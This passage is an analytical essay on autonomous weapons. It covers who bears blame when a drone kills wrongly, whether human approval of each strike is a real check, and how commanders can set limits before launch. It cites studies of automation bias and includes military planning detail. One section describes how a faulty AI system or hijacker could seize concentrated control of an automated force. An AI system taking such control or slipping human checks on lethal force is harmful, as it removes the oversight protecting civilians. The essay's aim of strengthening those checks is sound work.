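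Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her family. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. On a screening form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Green was guilty of his crimes, but Schieman argues that his leaders share the moral blame because they kept him on duty when he plainly couldn't limit force to legitimate targets. A captain who keeps using a drone that can't recognise ambulances makes a similar mistake.

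The comparison helps assign blame when the captain had a warning, as Green's commanders did, but not when the drone passed its tests and nobody had reason to doubt it. Schieman could reply that commanders have a demanding duty to understand their weapons. He expects autonomous weapons to spread blame among more people, which he finds scarier than a world where nobody could be held accountable. At some point, though, a captain has done everything anyone could reasonably ask, and the deaths are then an accident.

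The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts this but doesn't think it is new. Soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes and faulty missiles without committing crimes, so autonomous weapons would worsen the gap only if they caused more such deaths, and Heller expects them to cause fewer. Bo answers that armies don't publish reliable figures on how often soldiers pick the wrong target, so nobody can make the comparison properly. She also doesn't accept that the existing gap is inevitable, because people often call these deaths mistakes when the whole targeting process was careless.

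Bo is right that an existing gap in responsibility doesn't excuse a new one. But Heller's point seriously weakens Sparrow's argument, because if it is wrong to use any weapon that sometimes kills without anyone being to blame, it is also wrong to use artillery.

Filler goes further, arguing that any accountability gap results from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions. He warns that commanders can use an AI system as a "moral car wash", pointing to its scores and certificates so that the violence seems technically authorised and no longer their own. He prefers a simple weapon that commanders understand to an advanced one that they don't. His argument fits the ambulance case quite well, because an institution chose the software, the training and the setting for a lost link. It is less convincing for an error that careful people couldn't have foreseen, unless the choice to use any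 imperfect weapon counts as negligent.

Governments are moving towards Filler's language but say little about guilt. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 commentary, quotes an April text in which the chair of the UN expert group calls for "a responsible chain of command and control". Investigators can use a chain of command to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it alone which person has committed an offence.

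### Four different gaps

People disagree partly because they use "responsibility gap" for several different problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps in a 2021 article. The table shows how each one applies to the ambulance.

| Gap | What is missing | In the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed or punished | The sergeant and the captain both took reasonable care |
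| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in what happened | The sergeant can't say why the drone chose the ambulance |
| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to citizens | The army says that the software is secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers, the captain and the sergeant each assume that someone else checked how the drone treats ambulances |

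Sparrow's argument is about culpability, while Filler is mostly concerned with active responsibility, so they can both be largely right. The distinction also shows that a conviction might achieve little. If a court jailed the sergeant, the families would have someone to blame, but they might still not know why the drone attacked. The next captain might also assume, as before, that the engineers had tested the drone on ambulances.

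The gap in active responsibility seems the most urgent because closing it can prevent deaths. It is also the easiest to close, since an army can assign a named officer to check how the software treats ambulances, and can refuse to launch until that officer has signed off. The culpability gap may never close completely, and it shouldn't be closed by punishing people who did nothing wrong.

### Should the state pay without proof of guilt?

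Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, agrees with Sparrow that autonomous weapons will sometimes commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly. Unlike Sparrow, she concludes that in such cases the state should pay compensation and nobody should be convicted. A tort is a wrong for which the law makes someone pay compensation. For example, a factory owner may have to pay for an explosion without having committed a crime. Crootof's later article extended the idea to other civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks.

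This would help the ambulance crew's families, who would have to show that the state's drone killed their relatives, but not what the sergeant saw or the captain knew. Criminal courts could still try anyone who had acted with intent.

Payments would also give armies a reason to buy safer weapons. As an invented example, suppose an army flies 10,000 missions a year, one in 1,000 hits the wrong vehicle, and each wrong strike kills two people. At $1 million per death, the army would owe $20 million. A better camera that costs $500 per drone and halves the errors would cost $5 million and save $10 million in payments, so it would be worth buying on budget grounds alone. At present, an army usually pays nothing for these deaths unless someone proves a violation.

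There are good objections to these payments. A rich state might treat them as a fee for killing civilians, and they wouldn't punish a commander who deserves prison. Victims would also have to prove whose drone it was, which can be hard when the weapon destroys itself and sends no signals. Above all, states would have to agree to pay. Governments that won't accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons probably won't agree to open-ended payments, so an international scheme seems unlikely. A single state could still start its own, and it would pay little if its weapons are as accurate as it says.

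### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its builders. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In aviation, Elish found that control over flights had shifted steadily to automation while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Bo sees the same tendency in some cases about self-driving cars and wonders whether courts will treat operators of AI weapons the same way.

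A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control.

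The sergeant is in a similar position, with six machines instead of one. Suppose the link survives a little longer, and the log shows that an alert about the ambulance appeared nine seconds before the link failed. An investigator might conclude that the sergeant had nine seconds to press a button and didn't. The log doesn't show that the sergeant was looking at another drone, or that the screen had produced forty harmless alerts that hour. Filler notes that tracing a decision isn't the same as holding the right person accountable for it, and here a detailed record could make the unfairness worse.

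The idea of a crumple zone only partly describes the position of junior operators. War crimes law does little to shift blame onto them, because it requires intent and knowledge, and that requirement protects a sergeant at least as well as a captain. Military discipline is the greater danger, since negligence can be enough for punishment and the sergeant's failure is the easiest to see. Longo expects blame to fall on the nearest operator wherever organisations haven't assigned accountability to particular roles, and Filler warns that senior leaders can push it downwards by claiming they lacked knowledge or control.

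Real cases are mixed. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures. The people disciplined over Kunduz included a general as well as members of the aircraft's crew. In the navy, blame also moves up, but only as far as the ship's captain. None of these cases involved a junior soldier supervising a group of autonomous drones, so they can't show how an army would treat that soldier. But they suggest that armies with a strong tradition of command responsibility are less likely than a car company to blame only the person nearest the machine.

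The term would also be wrong for the drone pilots in Kherson. They could see the people they attacked and could have turned away, so they deserve blame, along with the commanders who encouraged them. To decide whether an operator is to blame or is a crumple zone, investigators need to know what the operator could see, how many seconds they had, what else they were watching and whether they were free to abort. In the sergeant's case, investigators should start with the captain's choice of a setting that let the drones carry on without a link.

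## Can approval of each strike be made a real check?

In the ambulance case, the sergeant could recall the drones but had no say over what they attacked. The main alternative is to have a person approve each strike. Deveraux warns the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. That advice is sound if approval is only a formality, but armies can change who approves strikes, how many requests that person gets, what they see and what happens if they refuse. Psychologists have tested some of these changes, mostly on civilians.

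### Who chooses the target?

The Australian Army article in The Cove sets out three arrangements for armed FPV drones:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Speed | Communications between people | Where The Cove would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot under a qualified observer | The observer | Slowest | A reliable link between observer and pilot during the attack | By default, for all planned attacks |
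| Target handed over before launch | A qualified person, who gives the pilot a grid reference and a description | Faster, unless the pilot needs a new target | None after launch for the assigned target, but a link for any other | Against a confirmed vehicle or gun position |
| Pilot as sole authority | The pilot | Fastest | None | Nowhere, under present training and rules |

Putting the pilot under an observer restores the division of labour that armies use for mortars. If jamming cuts the observer off from the pilot, the attack has to wait. The Cove accepts that this doesn't suit small teams that fight far apart with poor communications. It suggests that commanders approve sets of targets in advance, write faster procedures for fleeting targets and delegate authority to one person in each section or platoon.

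Delegation looks the most promising because an observer sitting beside the pilot can watch the same video and doesn't need a radio. The Cove leaves open whether armies should require both an observer and a pilot for every live attack. Requiring both could take more soldiers, although many FPV teams in Ukraine already have at least three people.

The Cove says that the observer arrangement has produced the best results in Ukraine, but gives no error rates to compare. One reader replied, also without figures, that making pilots depend on reconnaissance teams doesn't work.

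Assigning the target before launch works well for something like a dug-in gun. The pilot needs new permission to attack anything else, and must request it or abort if the gun has gone. The Cove blames most failures of this arrangement on commanders who reward aggression. The pilot must still look before striking, because a family may have walked up to the gun since the observer described it.

The Cove calls the pilot's sole authority "operationally flexible yet legally indefensible", which is a slight overstatement. Riflemen choose whom to shoot without asking an observer, and the law doesn't forbid a pilot to do the same. But a rifleman usually sees the target directly, while the pilot may be many kilometres away, watching compressed video. The Cove supports letting some pilots choose targets alone once they have earned a qualification comparable to an observer's.

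These arrangements assume that a pilot is flying the drone. If software finds the targets and sends requests for approval, an observer could answer them. If the drone has no link, only the handover before launch remains possible.

### Does a second approver catch more?

If two people each catch 70 per cent of errors and work independently, both will miss the same error 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they will catch 91 per cent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether real pairs match this. Sixty people searched mammogram-like images for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. People who worked alone found 40 per cent of the letters. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71 per cent, but also raised about twice as many false alarms.

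In a second experiment, the second member of each pair saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were perfect for three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had grown tired. Second checkers spent about a fifth less time on each image than first checkers. They found about a third of the letters that the imaginary partner had missed, roughly as many as people working alone found in the same images, so seeing the marks did little measurable harm.

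Seeing a partner's ratings may do more harm when the operator is busy. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which second checkers who also had other tasks cut their effort substantially when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Having two people watch a machine together may help even less. Two aviation studies found that pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than one person did. Two soldiers watching the same autonomous weapon could easily each assume the other was paying attention.

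All of this evidence is civilian, but the same arithmetic applies to strikes. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 40 per cent of the wrong targets and 4 per cent of the right ones. If an equally good second reviewer works independently and either of them can stop a strike, wrong strikes fall from 30 to 18, while right targets rejected rise from 38 to about 74.

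The benefit shrinks if both reviewers depend on the same bad information. If half of the wrong targets come from an outdated record and neither reviewer can detect the error, 34 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 40. The second approver should therefore have a different source, such as the current no-strike list or a newer image.

The second approver should also answer before hearing what the first person decided, especially if the first person is senior. Interview studies in hospitals, which Cymek cites, found that staff who double-check drug doses may defer to authority or neglect the check under time pressure. A corporal who knows that a captain has already approved the strike might defer in much the same way.

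### How many requests, and what if nobody answers?

A limit on weapons per operator would protect the time available to review each strike. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can control at once, is a poor basis for the limit because it doesn't measure how well the operator judges targets. A better basis is the number of approval requests and the time available for each.

Suppose a review takes 15 seconds on average, each weapon finds a possible target every two minutes, and the target stays available for one minute. If requests and review times vary randomly, as in the earlier queue, an operator with six weapons would decide 63 per cent of the requests in time. The figure rises to 86 per cent with four weapons and 95 per cent with two. A planner who wanted 95 per cent would limit each operator to two weapons.

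When a target is available for only 15 seconds, no limit on the number of weapons per operator can make approval a real check. Even with a single weapon, the operator would decide only 58 per cent of requests in time, because many reviews take longer than 15 seconds. Approval of each strike suits parked vehicles, gun positions and other targets that remain available long enough to review.

The safest default is for a weapon not to attack if the operator doesn't reach its request, which is the opposite of the default in Trabucco's example. With six weapons in the example above, the army would then lose 37 per cent of its targets. That would give commanders a strong reason to press operators to approve faster, so commanders would need to monitor how long approvals take as well as how many there are.

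Guns that defend ships against missiles need an exception, because waiting for approval could kill everyone aboard. Lost links are a harder problem, because if a drone always abandoned its attack when its link failed, an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack. An army could forbid a drone to attack if it loses its link before approval, but let it finish an approved attack if it loses the link afterwards.

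Each approval should expire. For a moving car that the drone can reach in about eleven seconds, an approval might last 15 seconds. For a gun in an empty field, it might last several minutes. Once the time ran out, the drone would have to break off and land somewhere safe. Expiry would stop a drone from acting on a judgement somebody made ten minutes earlier about a different scene, though it wouldn't help a child who steps out in the last five seconds.

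### What should the approver see?

Showing people how the software reached its answer could reduce blind approval. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this on 131 Australian students. In each of 200 missions, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time. In half the missions, a fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so a careful student could spot a missing factor or a wrong number.

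The fuller display raised the share of good advice that students accepted from 86 to 91 per cent. But it made no real difference to the share of bad advice they rejected, which was 73 per cent with it and 72 per cent without it. Students also decided faster and trusted the system more with the fuller display. An army that measured only speed and overall accuracy would call the display a success, even though it didn't make people less likely to approve bad advice.

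Some of the students also saw a label rating the software as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. They rejected 74 per cent of the bad advice when confidence was lower and 64 per cent when it was higher, but overall they did no better than students who saw no label. The labels apparently made them check advice more carefully when the software was less confident and less carefully when it was more confident.

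That is worrying for weapons, because software can misidentify an ambulance as a truck with high confidence. The labels in the experiment were also accurate on average, and a real system's may not be. Showing low confidence is still worthwhile if the operator can act on it, such as by taking another look at every low-confidence target, but operators should examine high-confidence targets too.

Letting people ask for the fuller display doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) worked with Australia's defence science agency to test this on a similar task. Students called up the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their accuracy didn't improve.

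*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants, of tasks other than approving strikes. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that an approver needs evidence they can check at a glance, such as a sharp picture of the vehicle's roof with the time it was taken. A long account of the software's reasoning could increase overreliance by looking thorough.

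The display could also leave out the recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared software that recommends an answer with software that shows evidence bearing on different hypotheses. Recommendations made people more willing to accept an answer, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a strike, the screen might show the evidence that the target is a military truck and the evidence that it is an ambulance, and leave the conclusion to the operator. The operator would probably be less willing to approve strikes, and would also reject more real military trucks.

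Refusing a strike should take no more work than approving one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected its mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that any requirement to give reasons cover agreement as well as disagreement. Operators won't type a paragraph under fire, but they could tap "weapon visible" or "military markings", and a reviewer could later check the reason against the video.

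### Judging before the machine's answer appears

Another approach is to make people state their own view before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, software that Catalan officials use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials see the software's assessment and then confirm or change it, so they never have to state their own view first. They disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, even though only about 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

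Agudo and colleagues had people in Spain read witness testimony and judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI system. In the first of two experiments, with 150 participants, the advice was right in two cases and wrong in the third. Some participants saw it before judging and others afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice misled people most when they saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues also summarise *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients. People in that experiment who decided before seeing the advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

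The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias. They were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A tired operator may skip through measures that slow the work down.

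In the military experiments, Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets all gave an answer before receiving any advice, yet many of the volunteers still abandoned correct answers when the robot disagreed. Judging first does little good if the operator can quietly switch to the machine's answer a second later. A better rule would be that a disagreement between operator and machine stops the strike until a second person has reviewed it. The operator's first answer would then count even if they changed their mind, and investigators would have a record of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends recording people's own views first, partly to create such a record.

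With weapons, a request for approval tells the operator that the software has picked a target, even if the label "rocket launcher" is hidden. One solution is to mix in objects that the software has classified as civilian, so that the operator has to decide what each one is. This would add work, perhaps doubling it if half of the images showed civilian objects. The extra work might be reasonable for planned attacks on vehicles behind the front, but not for a platoon under fire.

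### Planted errors and qualifications that lapse

People tend to miss things they rarely find, so an operator whose software is usually right may miss its errors. Airports deal with this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, as Cymek describes. Screeners then see threats often enough to keep looking for them, and their employer can measure how many they catch.

Armies could do the same in training, with ambulances labelled as trucks and farmers labelled as mortar crews. Doing it during real operations is much riskier, because a planted target that reached a real weapon could get someone killed, while an error in an airport's system only means that somebody searches a harmless bag. Recorded video in a simulator is safer, and operators could work through it between missions.

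Such tests need many planted errors to separate good operators from weak ones. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an operator who catches 90 per cent of errors would pass about 96 per cent of the time, and one who catches 60 per cent would pass only 5 per cent of the time. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker operator would pass about a third of the time. The errors should also be about as rare as in real use. If one target in 20 is wrong, a test with 20 errors needs 400 targets, which would take 100 minutes at 15 seconds each.

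Experience is no substitute for such a test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still misread more than half of these cases.

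The Cove proposes that armies create a formal targeting qualification for FPV pilots, like the ones that observers hold. The qualification should expire, because operators learn how one version of the software tends to fail and the next version may fail differently. An army could require a new test every six months and after any update that changes how the software recognises targets. If such updates arrive every week, this rule would ground many operators. Their commander might then have to choose between updating the software and keeping operators who understand the version they use, and should often delay the update.

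### An operator who can say no

Approval is a check only if the approver can refuse. Soldiers must refuse some orders. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders can use the order as a defence only if they were legally obliged to obey, didn't know that the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. An order to attack medics under a clearly visible red cross is manifestly unlawful, so it would be no defence. But an operator more often faces a blurred vehicle that might be an ambulance, and a corporal would find it hard to refuse that strike on the grounds that it is illegal.

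Armies can make this easier by treating an abort as part of the order instead of a refusal to obey it. The Cove recommends written procedures that give pilots explicit authority to abort, and a command culture that regards aborting as correct, not as a failure of initiative. A commander would then have no grounds to punish a pilot who broke off a strike because of honest doubt. It would also help if someone outside the unit reviewed any punishment that followed an abort, since the officer who wanted the strike is badly placed to judge it.

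Needless aborts can get soldiers killed, for example when the target is a tank about to fire on them. An army has to be able to remove an operator who aborts every strike, but it should base that decision on a pattern of aborts or a test with planted errors, not on a single abort. Most single aborts cost little, since a small drone costs a few hundred dollars and can sometimes come back for another attempt.

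Refusal also matters when nobody has made a mistake. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never require them to. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War about an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because such a man is "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the freedom to hold fire is essential to human dignity, and that autonomous weapons would remove it even if they obeyed the law better than people do.

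They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the argument, and that engineers might one day build weapons that hold back as people sometimes do. The argument is also hard to use in defense of approving strikes on a screen. Orwell held his fire partly because he could see the man holding up his trousers, but an operator who gets only an icon and a confidence score can't see anything that might make them hold fire. The freedom not to shoot does little to protect the person targeted unless the operator has a good view of them and some time to look.

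The same freedom can protect a whole society. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, writes that armies combine obedience with a little room for independent judgement. A soldier may question an order that doesn't fit the situation, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. If autonomous weapons replace these soldiers, control concentrates in the few people left at the top. One hacker, a faulty AI system or an officer planning a coup could then take control of much of the force.

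Suppose one operator in ten would refuse an order to attack a crowded market. If 30 operators each fly one drone, the chance that at least one refuses is 96 per cent. If three operators each control ten drones, the chance is 27 per cent. On average, a tenth of the drones stay on the ground in both cases. But with three operators, the order will usually be carried out without anyone objecting, reporting it or giving the others a reason to hesitate.

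Torges is right about the direction of the risk, though the Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson show how weak this protection can be. An approver who sees one vehicle at a time may also never realise that the strikes together amount to an attack on a town. Torges therefore turns to another safeguard, used for nuclear weapons, that requires more than one party to commit the force. Commanders tend to resist this rule because it constrains them, and their agreement is usually needed to introduce it. Requiring a second approver would make sense for releasing a large swarm, even in an army that wouldn't accept one for each drone.

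Requiring an operator to approve strikes they can't really refuse may also harm the operator. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, US Navy officer Alexander (2025) argues that operators may feel morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does under their authority. This could cause moral injury, which is lasting damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. The argument is theoretical, but it fits an operator who had only six seconds to veto a strike.

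### The shots that Ramos authorised

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

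Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he argues that letting a machine decide in close ground combat would be a mistake. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which by considering behaviour, context and intent, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

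Ramos's story is strange evidence for his conclusion, because he had elite troops, air support and good communications and still got it wrong. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos avoids that comparison, since the soldier in his story is exhausted and mistaken, but this makes it harder to see why such a person should make the final decision.

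The error doesn't show that a machine would have done better, either. Software given the same intercepts and reports of movement might well have fired too. One firefight can't settle the dispute between Heller and Bo over whether autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes than people, and it can't support Ramos's stronger claim that AI structurally cannot replace a person in close combat. Whether AI can do so depends on how well future systems interpret a crowded street, and the technology is improving quickly.

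The story does show how little protection agreement gives. Ramos had three reports that agreed, but they may not have been independent. Snipers who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to take any movement for the enemy, and so are the machine-gunners next to them. A second approver on the same ridge, with the same radio, would probably have said yes too. Ramos needed someone who knew where the other Rangers were and could stop him from firing.

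## Can commanders set the limits before launch instead?

Ramos's men might not have wounded two Rangers if their guns had been unable to fire towards friendly positions. Unlike a machine-gunner, an autonomous weapon can have that limit built in, because a commander can load a map of where it may attack. The weapon needs no radio link to follow the map. Several officers and researchers therefore want commanders to exercise most of their judgement before launch, while they still have time to think.

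The case for setting limits before launch starts from the fact that operators cannot approve each strike when jamming cuts the link or targets appear too fast. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey calls a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". He exaggerates, because approval can still work over a fibre-optic cable, but he is right that commanders should be responsible for decisions they actually make, at human speed and with adequate information.

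The law may allow commanders to set the limits before launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found no settled answer to how long before an attack, or how far away from it, people may make the judgements the law requires.

### Who may release the weapon?

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to write rules for using autonomous weapons, since its directive deals mostly with developing them. The proposal covers certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

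Planners and operators would earn certification through a course modelled on the one for the Army's joint fires observers, who help direct artillery and air strikes. They would study in a classroom and then pass simulated missions. One organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would oversee training and doctrine.

Authority here means which commanders may release a weapon. Deveraux suggests that a division or joint task force, usually led by a general, should decide whether to release a weapon that will search for targets deep in enemy territory. A brigade or even a battalion commander could release less controversial weapons. A lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of several hundred soldiers, so the captain in the ambulance case would have needed a superior's permission. Deveraux models these levels on American rules for long-range missiles and scatterable mines.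 If a trained staff plans a lawful attack and the right commander releases the weapon, that would count as the "appropriate" human judgement that the directive requires.

The person who releases a weapon need not be the one who switches it on. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a swarm of small drones shields a ground unit from enemy drones. Higher headquarters restricts the zone, and the mission commander's order specifies when the operator may activate the swarm. This seems sensible because headquarters has the no-strike list and the unit knows what is happening around it. If a weapon might encounter civilians, a brigade is probably a better minimum level of command than a battalion, because an American brigade normally has its own lawyer and a battalion usually doesn't.

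Restrictions would come mostly from a checklist that the staff completes for each mission. It covers flight paths, the area where the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. Deveraux doesn't want to limit these weapons to easily recognised targets such as tracked vehicles, because that would make them less useful. But looser limits can be dangerous even when everyone follows them. In another of the scenarios, drones watch an enemy supply road and may attack if they see three or more vehicles together, which would allow them to attack three buses evacuating a village.

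Under accountability, Deveraux places the investigations and the mishap database that should follow an unintended attack.

### Choosing a program, as on an Aegis warship

Carey's proposal is about what the commander decides. He starts with the program, by which he means all the instructions people give a weapon before it fires. These cover the kinds of target the weapon may attack, the rules it applies and how much autonomy it has.

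US Navy commanders already set limits in advance with Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radars to its missiles. Rather than approve every interception, the commander chooses among programs that give the system different amounts of freedom against different expected threats. For example, the commander might let Aegis fire automatically at incoming missiles but require approval before it fires at aircraft. The commander makes this choice deliberately, before the last few seconds in which a human would be too slow.

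Commanders can choose programs in practice, as they do with Aegis, but this doesn't prevent every disaster. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an airliner after apparently overruling the ship's combat system. Ships are also an unusually easy case. As Carey acknowledges, a warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people aboard for each machine. For a swarm of attack drones, the right program may change from one block of a town to the next, and jamming can prevent a commander from changing it in flight.

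David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested a more flexible program. As Carey describes it, the commander would assign weights to the considerations in the law of war, the weapon would calculate the best balance, and responsibility would rest with "the commander who set the weights". It would be easy to see who had decided what. But suppose a commander gives 10 points for destroying a rocket launcher and subtracts 4 for each expected civilian death. The weapon would strike if two deaths were expected but not if three were, whether the launcher was about to fire on a city or had run out of rockets. The military advantage of a strike depends on the circumstances at the time, so fixed weights are a poor substitute for judging whether the harm would be excessive.

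### One drone, three places

To let the program change without a radio message, Carey adds a map. The steps are roughly these:

1. Testers rate how reliably each weapon carries out each program.
2. Staff divide the battlefield into cells and classify the risk in each, mainly by whether civilians or friendly troops are there.
3. The commander sets a ceiling on autonomy for each cell and a period during which it applies.
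4. Someone loads the map before launch, and the weapon changes program by itself when it crosses a line or when the clock reaches a set time.
5. When the period expires, the weapon drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads new instructions.

Armies already use kill boxes, which are areas where forces may attack for a set time without further coordination, and no-fire areas, where they may not. Carey would also assign a level of autonomy to each zone.

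He gives the example of an attack drone that crosses a village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory. With invented distances and times, the commander's map might look like this:

| Place | Distance from launch | Ceiling | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 2 to 3 km | A person must approve each attack | Whole mission |
| Friendly platoon | 7 to 8 km | No attacks | Until the platoon confirms that it has left |
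| Empty enemy territory | 8 to 10 km | The drone may find and attack tanks by itself | 14:00 to 14:40 |

If the operator launches the drone at 14:10 and it flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it reaches the empty ground just before 14:15 and can search for 25 minutes, so a tank that appears at 14:41 is safe from it. If the commander had to choose one program for the whole flight, they would have to choose the platoon's, and the drone could not attack anything.

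Each strike in the village still needs approval, so if jamming cuts the link there, the drone is not allowed to attack. Carey would go further and let weapons with a high enough rating choose targets even in a cell that contains a hospital.

The map works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies. A drift of 1 per cent over 8 kilometres is 80 metres. A drone that calculates it has just reached the empty ground may still be 80 metres short of it, above the platoon, so the commander must move the boundary at least that far into the empty ground. The limit should apply to the target's position as well as the drone's. If the drone's estimate of the distance to a target can be off by 20 metres, the margin should grow from 80 to 100 metres.

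Searching makes the problem worse, because in 25 minutes the drone flies about another 42 kilometres, for a total of about 50. If the error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 500 metres. In a cell two kilometres square, a 500-metre margin on every side leaves a one-kilometre square in the middle, a quarter of the area. A drone can correct the drift by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently could. Carey answers that engineers can measure drift in advance, and that nobody should certify a drone to act autonomously in a cell if its position is too uncertain.

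### Orders for a weapon that nobody can reach

A map covers where and when a weapon may attack, but the commander may also want to decide in advance what it should do if something unexpected happens. In the 2023 chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposed an "advance control directive" for this purpose. She borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive that records which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

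The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would run the weapon through many simulated scenarios, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up long, dull missions. They would use these runs to work out what the weapon may do and what should trigger each action. The commander would then sign the directive. During the mission, the weapon would compare what it senses with the scenarios, act within the directive and keep a record for the commander to review once communications return. The team would use that record to improve the next directive.

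Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive, including the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which people may use it, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The item on responsibility separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. Devitt thinks that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, but doesn't endorse any particular use.

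Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical comparison. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to achieve what patients hoped for, because illness changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. That helps a little, but care directives fail mainly because circumstances change, and they change at least as fast in a war as in a hospital.

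She also sets a high standard for the process of making a directive. A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors misled the patient or discussed it only once. Similarly, a commander who lacked important facts about a mission can't take full moral responsibility for it. By that standard, staff who hid a known software fault from the commander would have undermined the whole directive.

Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but would leave more to the machine. The commander would state the purpose and list the events that the machine must report, and the machine would determine how to achieve that purpose.

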